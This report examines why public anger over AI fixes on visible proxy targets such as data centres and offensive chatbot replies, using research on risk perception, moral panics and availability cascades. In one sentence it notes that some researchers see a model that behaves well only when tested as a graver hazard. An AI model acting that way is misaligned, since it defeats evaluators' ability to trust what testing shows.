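# Why public controversies over AI fix on visible targets instead of underlying risks

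## What a proxy target is and how to recognise one

In November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 47 local measures on data centres, the warehouse-sized buildings whose computers train and run AI systems, and the side that wanted to restrict the buildings won 46 of them (Lundry, *Data Center Doldrums*, 2026). Some of those voters did not want a noisy building nearby. Others were worried about AI more broadly, and data centres were the part of it on the ballot. For this second group, the data centre was a proxy target, meaning a visible thing that people attack or regulate in place of the hazard that worries them.

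### Hazard, outrage and risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm, whether or not anyone is worried about it. Outrage is the anger and alarm that a hazard provokes, and people can be outraged by a small hazard and calm about a large one. Sandman (1993) paired the two terms in *Responding to Community Outrage*. He was a risk communication consultant whose clients were mostly companies and government agencies with angry neighbours.

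Sandman starts from a mismatch between how many people a hazard kills each year and how much it upsets people. Across a long list of hazards, rankings on these two measures correlate at about 0.2, so deadliness accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in how upset people get. His book has no footnotes, so the figure is best read as a consultant's rule of thumb.

Specialists in risk assessment define risk as magnitude times probability: how bad the event would be, multiplied by how likely it is. Sandman renames that product "hazard", puts everything else that worries people under "outrage", and writes

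Risk = Hazard + Outrage

Sandman's formula adds hazard to outrage, but the two share no unit, so the plus sign isn't literal arithmetic. For technical readers he writes R = f(H,O), meaning only that risk is some function of the two. He wanted to settle a disagreement over the word "risk". Experts who call a risk tiny are talking about the hazard, while neighbours who call the same risk intolerable are talking about whether anyone asked them, whether they have any control, whether the burden is fair and whether they can trust the company. Sandman illustrates the difference with two skiers who face the same slope and the same chance of a broken leg. One decided to go skiing, while a stranger dragged the other out of bed, fitted the skis and pushed.

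Sandman defines "hazard" as magnitude times probability. He admits that this clashes with normal usage, in which a cylinder of toxic gas is the hazard and the risk is the chance and consequence of a leak. The normal usage suits the study of controversies better because people attack things rather than calculated quantities. This report therefore calls the cylinder the hazard and uses magnitude times probability to measure how large a hazard it is.

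The same book describes something close to a proxy target. A company plans an incinerator in secret and does not return a neighbour's calls. The neighbour thinks this is wrong, but law and custom treat hazard as the only proper basis for a decision. The neighbour therefore argues that the incinerator threatens the family's health, and in time comes to believe it. The company adds health monitoring to its plans but does nothing about the secrecy, and the neighbour stays angry. In *Risk = Hazard + Outrage*, a report of one of Sandman's talks, Schmidt (2001) writes that regulators order expensive equipment because they have no power to order an apology.

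### The two-question test

Suppose the target vanished overnight and all else stayed the same. How far would the hazard fall? And how far would the outrage fall?

Suppose a hazard of 100 units provokes 100 units of outrage, and one visible target accounts for 10 units of the hazard and 90 of the outrage. Removing the target leaves 90 units of hazard but only 10 of outrage, so most of the danger remains with much less public pressure to address it. If the target instead accounted for 90 units of hazard and 10 of outrage, people would be neglecting it. If it accounted for 90 of each, the outrage would be well directed.

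Nobody can measure either quantity in units like these, but the arithmetic is useful because it requires separate answers to two questions that people tend to merge in a heated argument. The test assumes that all else stays the same, which excludes the possibility that the company builds in the next county or that the public finds something new to be angry about. Both happen, so the test gives the share that a target carries now and does not predict what a ban would achieve.

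Asking how much the hazard would fall if the target were removed also helps to sort proxy targets into kinds. If the hazard would fall a good deal, the target is a lever, meaning that the hazard depends on it and restricting it reduces the hazard. If the hazard would hardly change, the target is either a symptom or a symbol, and the way to tell which is to ask whether the target would disappear if the hazard did. A symptom would, because it is evidence of the hazard, as a fever is evidence of an infection. Removing it hides the hazard without reducing it. A symbol would remain, because it is neither evidence of the hazard nor a cause of it and only stands for it in people's minds.

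| Kind | Does the hazard fall if the target goes? | Does the target go if the hazard goes? | An AI illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Hardly | Yes | A chatbot's racist reply, which a filter can block while the model behind it stays as it was |
| Lever | Yes | Not necessarily | The specialised chips needed to train a very capable model, for those who hold that such models are the underlying risk |
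| Symbol | No | No | The head office of an AI company, where protesters gather because software has no address |

The target with 10 units of hazard and 90 of outrage is a weak lever. Whether it counts as a lever at all is a matter of degree, and the test sets no cut-off.

One target can also be several of these things. A data centre is a lever for anybody who fears the most capable AI systems, because those systems need buildings full of chips. Garimella (2026) makes a related point in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash*, that ordinary people have power over the largest technology companies because they control the land, zoning and permits those companies need. For a teacher angry about essays written by chatbots, the same building is almost purely a symbol, since refusing one site changes nothing in the classroom. It is not a proxy for the family next door, whose sleep its fans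 disturb. The racist reply in the table is both evidence of a problem in how the company trained the model and a small injury to the person who reads it, so a filter prevents the injury but hides the training problem.

### Panics, exaggerations, scapegoats and plain complaints

Sociologists have an older term, "moral panic", for public alarm that seems to have gone wrong. Cohen (1972), in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, based his account of it on the Mods and Rockers, two British youth groups whose disturbances at seaside towns received heavy newspaper coverage in the 1960s. In his account, a panic begins when a condition, an episode or a group of people comes to look like a threat to society's values. The mass media present it in a stereotyped form. Editors, bishops and politicians defend those values, and accredited experts announce diagnoses and solutions. People devise ways of coping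 or, more often, fall back on old ones. The condition then disappears, sinks out of sight, or gets worse and becomes more visible. Cohen called the young people at the centre of the panic "folk devils", "visible reminders of what we should not be".

A moral panic is a course of events, while a proxy target is a relation between what people attack and what harms them, so a panic may or may not involve one. In his introduction to the third edition, Cohen describes a panic that did. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler, James Bulger, near Liverpool. The trial judge remarked that violent videos might be part of the explanation, and this soon became a story that one of the killers' fathers had rented the horror film *Child's Play 3*. *The Sun* staged a public burning of horror videos, and Scotland's largest video chain burnt its copies. Four months later a senior police inspector disclosed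 that checks on the family homes and the rental lists had found neither that film nor anything like it. On the police's evidence, the film was a symbol, because it drew a great deal of outrage but posed no hazard.

Sandman (2013), in *Outrage versus moral panic*, distinguishes moral panic from outrage by who is angry at whom. Majorities typically feel moral panic about minorities who offend them, while ordinary people typically feel outrage at the powerful. Outrage need not be disproportionate or short-lived. Sandman says he knows little about moral panic theory, but Cohen's conditions for a successful panic support his distinction. One condition is a "suitable enemy", a soft target with little power. Cohen thinks the British police avoided becoming folk devils after the botched investigation of Stephen Lawrence's murder partly because they were not a soft target. Large AI companies are not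 soft targets either, so "moral panic" is a poor name for anger at them, whether or not the anger is justified.

An exaggerated fear has the right target but overstates the hazard. Cohen supposes, for the sake of argument, that a country receives about 200 false asylum claims a year, and observes that talk of it being "flooded" with them would then be out of proportion. If those claims stopped, the small hazard they pose would disappear. The fear therefore passes the test for good aim, because the target accounts for all of the hazard and all of the outrage, and people are wrong only about how large the hazard is. Only a misplaced reaction has a proxy target. Cohen calls a reaction "misplaced or displaced" when it is directed at something other than the "real" problem, and distinguishes this from exaggeration.

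A scapegoat takes the blame for harm that somebody else did, or that nobody did. The Open University, in teaching material on Cohen, describes folk devils in almost these terms, as invented figures onto whom people could project their problems and anxieties. A scapegoat has to be someone who can be blamed, such as a person, a group or an organisation. A proxy target can be a building, a sentence on a screen or a number in a statute, and its opponents need not blame it for any harm. Acting on a proxy target may also give people some influence over the underlying risk, whereas punishing a scapegoat does not address the cause of the harm.

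Some complaints are only about the visible target itself. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports a survey that asked 1,000 American adults to describe the sources of opposition to data centers in their own words. In response, 28 percent named the environment, 15 percent quality of life and 10 percent utility costs, while 13 percent expressed distrust of AI and its industry. Someone who complains that a data center's fans are loud, and means only that, is objecting to the hazard that concerns them rather than to a proxy for it.

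### Two limits of the concept

Someone has to define the hazard before anyone can say how many of the test's "100 units" a target carries. A data centre may carry all of them if the hazard is a dry well, but its effect on the local water table is irrelevant if the hazard is loss of human control over AI. Even people who agree that voters were attacking a stand-in can disagree about what it stood for. Lundry calls the 2026 vote an affordability election in which data centres were the part that voters could see, so on his reading the underlying risk is the household bill. AI campaigners would name a different risk, though they disagree among themselves about which one. Anyone who calls a target a proxy therefore needs to say whose view of the underlying risk they are using.

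Deferring to experts does not remove the difficulty. Sandman lists reasons to distrust them: some interest groups have a lot of money at stake in "proving" that risks are small, the consensus was wrong about radiation and DDT, and quantitative risk assessment is new and inexact. He still thinks that when experts and the public disagree about the size of a risk, the experts are more likely to be right. Cohen's critics asked him why the sociologist's view of the proper reaction was always the correct one. He granted the tension and replied that only a prior commitment to some outside goal, such as human rights or equality, lets anyone judge one panic more specious than another, but that the factual claims inside a panic can still be checked. The same distinction applies to chatbots. One can check whether a filter leaves the underlying model unchanged, but the test cannot settle whether the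 insult or the model matters more, because that depends on what one cares about.

The concept of a proxy target can also be used to dismiss people's complaints. Anyone who says "they are not really angry about the noise" has a reason to leave the noise alone. Cohen illustrates this with an invented newspaper exchange. A tabloid reports that a schoolgirl has attacked a teacher with scissors. A liberal columnist warns of a moral panic and says the real problems are racism in the schools and the pressures that immigrant parents put on their daughters. A conservative paper answers that the term "moral panic" is used to play down the fears of teachers, pupils and parents who live with violence every day. Meyrat (2026), in *The AI industry's biggest mistake is treating voters like idiots*, similarly objects to treating opponents of data centres as radicals or dupes of China.

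Sandman knew that his vocabulary had this weakness. He concedes in his 1993 book that calling the public's view "outrage" encourages technical managers to dismiss it as mere emotion, and in *Seven Conclusions about Hazard and Outrage* (Sandman, 1991) he insists that outrage "isn't just a distraction from hazard". Still, he wrote the 1993 book for officials and companies who already believed that their hazard was small, and who therefore had an interest in finding that a complaint was about something other than the hazard.

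### How to tell when people mean what they say

The best evidence of whether a target is a proxy is what happens to the objections after someone fixes the named harm but leaves the target in place. Suppose residents object to the noise of a cooling plant. If the operator fits quieter fans and the objections stop, the complaint was about noise. If the residents then object to the traffic, and later to the company's owner, the noise may have been a proxy for something else.

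The inference is much safer in the first case than in the second. Residents may keep complaining after a repair because the repair failed, because nobody trusts the company's measurements, or because they had several literal complaints and began with the worst. Sandman's incinerator example is open to the same kind of alternative explanation. Health monitoring records harm but does not reduce it, so a neighbour who had feared for the family's health from the start would also have stayed angry.

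Sandman proposes another check, which is to change what people believe about a harm without changing the harm itself. In his thought experiment, a scientist convinces a roomful of citizens that broccoli causes more cancer than dioxin, an industrial pollutant. When asked which of the two the government should regulate, they still say dioxin. They no longer believe dioxin causes more cancer but still want it regulated, so that belief was not driving their demand. But Sandman supplied the audience's answer himself, and a literal-minded person could also give it, because broccoli feeds people and dioxin in the air benefits nobody. The thought experiment shows how to run the check, but it is not evidence of how people would respond.

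Knowing that a belief is sincere doesn't tell us where it came from, either. In *Hazard Versus Outrage*, Sandman cites three simulation experiments that he and his colleagues published in 1993. He concludes that outraged people tend to think the hazard is serious, and that arguing with them about its size does little until someone has dealt with the outrage. If he is right, the incinerator's neighbour could sincerely fear for the family's health and still have developed that fear because nobody returned the telephone calls.

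Votes are especially hard to interpret. In Wilmington, Ohio, a developer's deal for data centres reportedly fell apart in the summer of 2026, and in November about 80 percent of voters still overturned the council's four rezonings, according to Lundry. The rezonings opened about 546 acres to any developer's data centres, so a voter who cared only about water and noise still had good reason to turn out, even though the result looks like anger that continued after its target was gone.

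## Why people judge the visible feature in place of the hazard

The danger of AI is hard for voters to judge because there is no table of past losses to consult, experts disagree, and the worst outcomes have not happened. Whether a data center should be built beside a school is a much easier question, and people can answer it while believing they have judged the danger of AI. Psychologists have studied this kind of substitution for decades, mostly with questions unrelated to AI.

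### Answering an easier question

In attribute substitution, someone sets out to judge one property of a thing but instead judges another that comes to mind more readily. Kahneman and Frederick (2002) used this term in *Representativeness Revisited*, and *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2003) describes how the substitution happens.

A person asked for something that takes effort to work out, such as a probability, can answer instead from an impression that takes none, such as how similar two things are or whether something is good or bad. The impression is close enough to the question to pass for an answer, and the person converts it into whatever the question calls for, such as a percentage, a sum of money or a yes. Deliberate reasoning could catch the swap, but people check their first impressions only lightly. Frederick told students that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and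 that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, then asked for the price of the ball. Half of a Princeton group and 56 percent of a Michigan group failed to give the correct answer of five cents, although a few seconds of arithmetic would have ruled out the tempting answer of ten cents.

Strack and colleagues asked college students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. When the happiness question came first, the two answers correlated at 0.12. When the dating question came first, the correlation was 0.66. Kahneman thinks the dating question evoked a feeling about the students' love lives, which they then reported as their happiness. He admits that this is an inference, since nobody observed the students substituting one feeling for the other.

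An experiment that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1973 gives more direct evidence. One group of participants estimated how many graduate students were in each of nine fields. Another group read a sketch of "Tom W.", an orderly and unsociable student with a taste for corny puns, and ranked the fields by how closely he resembled a typical student in each. A third group, all psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in them. The researchers had told this group that the sketch came from personality tests of doubtful validity, so they should have relied mainly on the size of each field. Instead, they ranked the fields in almost the same order as the group that judged resemblance. Their rankings correlated at 0.98 with that group's rankings and at −0.63 with the estimated sizes of the fields. The second correlation is negative because the researchers wrote the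 sketch to resemble students in small fields.

Kahneman's term "target attribute" can cause confusion here because it means the property a person intends to judge. In a public controversy that would be the hazard, while the proxy target supplies the easier property that people judge instead. Someone makes this substitution when they wonder how dangerous a chatbot is and answer with how disgusting its racist reply was.

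Judging the visible feature in place of the hazard isn't always a mistake. Kahneman's examples of good intuition include a nurse who notices the subtle signs of heart failure before she can explain them. Quick impressions work well when the easily noticed features are also the ones that matter, and when people have had long practice. Kahneman warns that easily noticed features may not be relevant, and the public has had little practice with AI hazards. In the terms of the two-question test, the substitution does the most damage when the visible feature is a symbol and the least when it is a strong lever.

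### Paying more for less cover

This kind of error is easy to spot in insurance, because logic can show which of two policies is worth more. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions*, asked consumers about hypothetical policies, including $100,000 of life cover for a flight to London. Johnson (2004) reports in *Rediscovering Risk* that people offered to pay an average of $14.12 for a policy against death from terrorism, and about $12 for one against death from any cause. The any-cause policy pays out whenever the terrorism policy would, and in many other cases too, so it cannot be worth less.

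In the same study, the gap was much larger for hospital insurance. People offered $89.10 for cover against disease and $69.55 for cover against accidents, but only $41.53 for cover against a hospital stay for any reason. Buying the disease and accident policies separately at those prices would cost $158.65, nearly four times the price of the policy that covers both.

Johnson attributes this to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. News coverage makes some examples much easier to recall than others. The word "terrorism" brings a scene to mind, unlike "all causes." Hogarth (2002), in *Insurance and safety after September 11, 2001*, also attributes the higher offers to the explicit scenario. The hospital figures suggest that the scenario need not be spectacular, since even the ordinary words "disease" and "accident" raised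 the offers. In both cases people valued a named part of a hazard above the whole, which resembles what happens when a controversy settles on a proxy target.

People can also ignore numbers once they have a picture in mind. Desvousges and colleagues asked how much households would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 in the group asked about saving 2,000 birds, $78 in the group asked about 20,000 and $88 in the group asked about 200,000. Kahneman thinks the respondents based their answers on the emotion they felt when they pictured one drowning bird. If he is right, one screenshot of an offensive chatbot reply may alarm people about as much as a report that the chatbot produced a million such replies.

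Letting people compare the options side by side is a partial remedy. Alevy and colleagues sold sets of sports cards similar to those in an earlier experiment, where the larger set was the smaller one plus a few cards in poor condition. When inexperienced bidders saw only one set, they offered an average of $4.05 for the small set and $1.82 for the large one. Bidders who saw both offered $2.89 for the small set and $3.32 for the large one, so the error disappeared. People seldom get to make such comparisons in a public controversy. In a ballot measure on a data centre, they vote on the building alone, without other ways of dealing with AI to compare it with.

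### Dread, novelty and the warning accident

From the 1970s onward, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues used an approach they called the psychometric paradigm to measure what makes a hazard feel risky. They asked people to rate how risky various activities and technologies were, how risky each ought to be and how strictly the government should regulate it. People also rated each hazard's characteristics, such as whether exposure was voluntary and whether scientists understood the hazard. The researchers averaged the ratings for each hazard and applied factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions behind many overlapping ratings.

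*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987), a review of the research, describes two main dimensions in how people judge hazards. "Dread" combines fear, lack of control and the potential for catastrophe. "Unknown risk" describes hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. The public's sense of risk was most closely related to dread. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed expected deaths instead. In one comparison, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth.

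Dread explains why a hazard can provoke strong feelings, but not why those feelings settle on a particular event or object. Slovic's idea of signal value comes closer to explaining that. An accident has high signal value when people take it as a warning of worse to come. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond their families and friends, because people understand railways. A small nuclear reactor accident can alarm a whole country because it suggests that nobody has the technology under control. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it led to much stricter regulation and lasting public opposition to nuclear power.

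Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) examined why events that experts rate as minor can draw strong public concern. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, they looked for the answer in how hazards interact with psychological, social and cultural processes.

Reacting to a signal can be sensible. If a chatbot's racist reply is a symptom of how the company trained it, a reader has reason to worry about more than that reply. But people can also misread a signal. Hogarth recalls that the anthrax letters of autumn 2001 seemed to the American public to signal a far greater danger because they came so soon after the September 11 attacks. A year later, there was considerable doubt that the same organisation was responsible for both.

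People's perceptions of risk vary widely around the psychometric averages. Johnson notes that white men in the United States see less risk in many activities than women and non-white men do, and tend to trust technology more. A hazard's average position on the dread scale may therefore be a poor guide to what a particular group of protesters fears.

### Letting dislike answer for danger

People also judge risk by affect, a quick feeling of liking or disliking. Slovic and his colleagues call this the affect heuristic. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested it in two experiments in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. In one, participants rated the risks and benefits of various technologies and activities. Those who thought a technology was very beneficial tended to think it carried little risk, and this link was stronger under time pressure. In the other, participants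 read a passage that described either the risks or the benefits of a technology, such as nuclear power, as high or low. The passage tended to shift their ratings of the quality it had not mentioned, so reading about large benefits made the technology seem safer.

Kahneman considers such judgments biased because costs and benefits generally rise together among the options people actually choose between. The second experiment is stronger evidence than the negative correlation, which might only mean that people know of some technologies that are both safe and useful. That would not explain why news about benefits changes someone's view of the risks. The experiment also supports Sandman's claim that outraged people come to think a hazard is serious. A resident who hates a data centre for its noise could come to think AI more dangerous in the same way, although Finucane and colleagues did not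 test anything that specific.

Strong emotion can also distract people from probability. Rottenstreich and Hsee found that people paid less attention to the odds when the outcome was a kiss or an electric shock than when it was money. Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, argues that people who feel strong emotion focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is, and that the law often responds to the resulting fear. Neglecting probability may be reasonable when nobody knows it, as with many AI hazards, but it draws attention to whichever outcome is easiest to feel strongly about.

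### Someone to punish

People can judge a feature or an event in place of the hazard. In a controversy they also need someone to be angry at, and two sets of experiments examine how they choose that target.

In *The Devil You Know*, Small and Loewenstein (2005) studied a game for money in which players who had cooperated could penalise one who had not. For some players, a particular offender had already been picked at random, while for others the offender would be picked later. Neither group learned anything else about the offender. Players still punished the identified offender more severely, and their reported anger accounted for the difference. Small and Loewenstein concluded that any feeling, whether sympathy or anger, is stronger toward an identified target.

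Rothschild, Landau and colleagues (2012), in *A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating*, studied why people blame a target excessively. They told some participants that people like them had caused environmental damage, and told others that its causes were unknown. Both messages increased the blame that participants put on a scapegoat, the first through guilt and the second through a reduced sense of personal control. Participants had less need of a scapegoat after the first message if they could reaffirm their moral worth, and after the second if they could reaffirm their sense of control.

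On this account, a target must be a plausible culprit to relieve people's guilt. To restore their sense of control, it must also make the harm understandable, because a known company with known motives is less unsettling than a cause nobody can identify. Cohen's "suitable enemy" was weak, but a scapegoat for a large harm must look strong enough to have caused it. A big AI company easily does, and its users may feel some guilt. However, neither team studied AI, and a company that people blame may be at fault.

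The research on identified targets has a replication problem. Its best-known finding is the identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to give more to one named person in need than to many anonymous ones. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) tested 1,004 participants in a replication of a classic 2007 experiment and found an effect of practically zero. Their participants made hypothetical donations, whereas those in the original gave real money, so the failed replication does not settle whether the effect exists.

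Maier and colleagues tested generosity, not punishment, so their failed replication does not overturn Small and Loewenstein's result. It does weaken the theory behind that result, because Small and Loewenstein had used one mechanism to explain both anger at identified wrongdoers and sympathy for identified victims. If the mechanism does not hold for sympathy, the anger needs a separate explanation. The failed replication does not affect the insurance experiments, the psychometric ratings or the affect heuristic, because none of them depends on identifying a person.

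### How people rate the risks of AI

Researchers have begun to apply psychometric methods to AI. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 people in Germany to judge 71 statements about what AI might do in future, on subjects from medical care to warfare. Participants rated how likely, risky and beneficial each development was, and how good or bad it was overall. They considered many of the developments likely but risky and of limited benefit. Across the statements, perceived risk and benefit accounted for about 96 percent of the variation in the overall ratings, with benefit mattering more. Perceived likelihood had no significant relation to the overall ratings.

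The last result resembles Sunstein's probability neglect, but it could also arise without bias. A person can reasonably call a development bad without thinking it likely, just as a flood would be bad in a desert, where floods are unlikely. The 96 percent is also less impressive than it looks, because averaging the ratings for each statement removes most of the disagreement between individuals. And since the same people gave all the ratings in one sitting, a general liking or dislike of AI could have influenced all of them, as the affect heuristic predicts.

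*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts. It found that 56 percent of the public and 25 percent of the experts were extremely or very concerned about AI causing job losses. For inaccurate information from AI, the figures were 66 percent of the public and 70 percent of the experts. A chatbot's wrong answer is a highly visible failure, and the experts were at least as concerned about it as the public, so the two groups do not divide into a public worried about visible failures and experts worried about hidden ones.

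Both teams had collected their responses by the end of 2024, before most of the controversies covered in later sections. They also asked about AI risks one by one, so respondents never had to choose between a hazard and a visible feature that stands in for it. The ratings show what people worry about, but not whether anyone judged the feature in place of the hazard.

### From insurance to politics

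Laboratory choices about insurance differ greatly from a vote on a data centre. Participants in the flight experiment had no money at stake and priced an unfamiliar product with little time to think. Some related errors do appear in real markets. Johnson describes how New Jersey and Pennsylvania accidentally ran an experiment on car insurance. People could give up the right to sue for pain and suffering in return for a discount, or pay a surcharge to have that right. The two offers can be economically identical, but presenting them differently changed the amount of insurance sold by a billion dollars. This is good evidence that wording affects real purchases, though the wording concerned gains and losses rather than a vivid danger.

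Other evidence from insurance points the opposite way. *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2012) reports that property insurance moved from policies that covered only named causes to policies that cover every cause except named exclusions. If customers always valued cover against a named cause more highly, insurers would have had reason to keep selling it separately. *Corporate Demand for Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther, 2011) found that demand for terrorism cover among more than 1,800 large American corporations was not very different from their demand for ordinary property cover. Corporations employ people to think about insurance, and experienced card traders made smaller errors than novices, so the mistakes in these experiments may be typical mainly of people who are new to a decision.

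Most voters are new to AI policy. They also have less reason than an insurance buyer to check their first impression, because one vote rarely decides anything, whereas a bad insurance policy costs the buyer money. But a campaign lasts for months, and opponents have a strong incentive to point out what a proposal leaves out. The experiments make it plausible that some voters let their opinion of a building stand in for an opinion of AI, but they can't show how many voters do this.

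Behaviour that looks like substitution may also be a sound response to new information. Hogarth reports that passenger traffic on major American airlines fell by 25 to 33 percent in October 2001, the month after the September 11 attacks. The vividness of the attacks probably frightened some people off planes. But the attacks had also revealed a weakness in airline security, and nobody yet knew whether more would follow.

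### What makes a target attractive

This research implies that a target attracts people if they can picture it, name it, blame someone for it and act on it.

The best-supported explanation is that people can picture the visible target, since the availability heuristic and the drowning-birds study both depend on mental images. People can photograph a data centre or share a screenshot of an offensive reply. Some researchers consider a model that learns to behave well only when it is being tested a more serious hazard, but people have no comparable image of it.

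Naming a cause can affect people's judgment even when the name doesn't bring a specific image to mind. People offered more for hospital insurance that covered "disease" or "accident" than for insurance that covered "any reason", although neither word describes a particular event. This may be one reason a single figure for a model's size can become a target even when hardly anyone can imagine what the figure means, but that extrapolates from a finding about insurance.

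People tend to focus on problems they can blame on someone, although the evidence for this comes from the less secure experiments on punishment and scapegoating. This tendency helps to explain why a racist reply from a named company's chatbot can cause more anger than a gradual loss of jobs across many employers. The chatbot has an owner who could have prevented the reply, while the job losses come from thousands of separate decisions.

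None of these experiments varied whether people could do anything about a target, so the case for the last feature rests mostly on argument. The scapegoating results suggest that people look for a way to regain control, and a target they can restrict offers one. They may also choose such a target without any confusion. A voter may know that the building is only a small part of what worries her and oppose it because it is the part she can do something about. Wilmington residents could vote on the rezonings but not on how any company trains its models.

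## How groups, media and forums settle on one target

Controversies over AI tend to converge on the same target. If people each judged AI on their own, by whatever feature came most easily to mind, their anger ought to scatter. One person would object to a data centre, another to a chatbot's insult, another to a friend's lost job. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) described the same puzzle in American health scares in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. Mental shortcuts explain why one person misjudges a risk, but not why millions misjudge the same one at the same time.

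### How a claim gains from repetition

"Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation" (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how public concern can settle on one risk through an availability cascade, a self-reinforcing process in which a claim grows more believable because people repeat it more often. People repeat the claim partly because they take others' apparent belief as evidence and partly because they want social approval.

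The informational motive is to learn from others. Someone who knows little about a chemical takes the neighbours' alarm as evidence that it is dangerous. Kuran and Sunstein see nothing irrational in this. But the next neighbour then counts that person's alarm as further evidence, although it contains no new information.

People who doubt the claim protect their reputations and avoid blame by keeping quiet or pretending to agree. Their doubts then disappear from public conversation, so anyone trying to learn from it hears more one-sided views. Constant talk about the danger also gives people more examples to recall, which makes the danger seem more likely through the availability heuristic.

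A cascade requires some people's fear to cause fear in others. If a million viewers watch a plane crash on television and each is frightened separately, the availability heuristic is at work, but there is no cascade because the viewers haven't influenced each other. The term doesn't imply that the fear is mistaken. Kuran and Sunstein count the struggle for black civil rights among their examples, and they think campaigns of this kind often bring neglected problems to light.

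An "availability entrepreneur" is someone who deliberately tries to start a cascade. They may work in government, the media, charities or companies, and their motives may be selfish, altruistic or both. Businesses that want limits on lawsuits publicise a few enormous damages awards, while environmental groups publicise a few notorious accidents. Because campaigners choose these examples, their judgment may shape the target of a controversy as much as the public's does.

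### Alar and the apple

One of Kuran and Sunstein's cases is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer and improve their looks. About 1 percent of Alar is UDMH, a carcinogen. In January 1989 the manufacturer, Uniroyal, was halfway through a two-year study in rats and mice. Moderate doses of Alar had not changed the number of tumours, but high doses of UDMH had increased it. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, used these interim results to calculate that about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer.

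The television programme *60 Minutes* reported the claim in front of a picture of an apple marked with a skull and crossbones. The NRDC had planned for consumers to hear the message from many outlets within a short time, so that the story would keep going without further help. Shops and school canteens removed apples. One caller asked officials whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the risk at one in 111,000, but demand had already collapsed, and Uniroyal stopped selling Alar in the United States before the end of the year. The EPA later lowered its estimate to one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the NRDC's figure.

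Critics dispute the implication that the fear was baseless. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge in a footnote that David Rall and Philip Landrigan, writing in the *Washington Post* in 1998, argued that the case against Alar rested on solid science. The apple growers sued over the broadcast and lost because the judge found that they could not prove its damaging statements false, but the judge did not find that the statements were true. A United Nations panel thought even the EPA's lower figure too high, whereas Kuran and Sunstein themselves call one in 250,000 "doubtless a nontrivial risk". They add that their theory does not depend on any one example. That is fair, because a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, but for the same reason, showing that a fear spread in a cascade is not enough to discredit it.

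The evidence for the reputational motive is weaker than for the informational one in the Alar case. Kuran and Sunstein plausibly argue that no official wants to seem lax about children's health, but they don't identify anyone who hid doubts about Alar, and the EPA published its much lower estimate during the scare. Their account of Love Canal is more convincing. Love Canal was a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a dump where the Hooker Chemical Company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. In 1978 residents shouted at the state's governor that he was a murderer, and people who questioned alarming health studies were accused of helping a cover-up. Kuran and Sunstein consider the danger there unproven, but Lois Gibbs, who led the residents, still called it poisoning when she reissued her book on the episode 20 years later.

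Alar also shows how a campaign narrows to one target. The actress Meryl Streep founded a group called Mothers and Others for Pesticide Limits, but the public scare was about a single pesticide. People who saw pesticides in general as the underlying risk had won only a very small part of the argument. Growers soon replaced Alar with other products, which Kuran and Sunstein warn might also be hazardous.

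### A hundred people and two petitions

Luck may partly explain why the scare settled on that chemical and not another. Granovetter (1978) showed that a small change can reduce a mass movement to a single protester. He defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group they would have to see join first. An "instigator" has a threshold of zero and will riot alone. Cautious people, who have more to lose from an arrest, might wait for 80 or 90 percent.

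A crowd of 100 people might have thresholds from 0 to 99, with one person at each number, where a threshold is the number of rioters a person must see before joining. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, the person with a threshold of 1 sees one rioter and joins, the person with a threshold of 2 sees two and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the threshold of 1 were 2 instead, the average would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the riot would shrink from 100 people to one, because everyone except the instigator would be waiting for at least two rioters.

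The same arithmetic applies to targets. Imagine that these 100 people live in one town and share one worry about AI. One petition opposes a proposed data centre, and another calls for the state to inspect how AI companies train their models. Everybody has the same threshold for both petitions, except for one resident. She is willing to be the second to sign against the data centre, but she finds AI training hard to explain, so she would rather be third to sign the other petition. The petition against the data centre collects 100 names and the other collects one. A reporter comparing them would conclude that the town cares far more about the data centre, even though 99 of its 100 residents were equally ready to sign either petition.

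The example also shows how an organiser can help one target gain support when an equally worrying one would stall. Once the threshold of 1 has become 2, two people are each waiting for two others to sign. If a canvasser persuades them to sign together, each can count the instigator and the other, and the remaining 97 follow in turn. Gibbs canvassed door to door at Love Canal with a petition and what she called a set speech.

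Granovetter designed his crowd to be fragile, with each person supplying the one participant the next person needs. In a town with a few extra people willing to sign early, one hesitant resident would make no difference. Real thresholds also vary systematically with the target. Many people will sign early against a noisy building because they run little risk of looking foolish. Chance matters most in the model when two targets are about equally easy to support.

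### What drops out along the way

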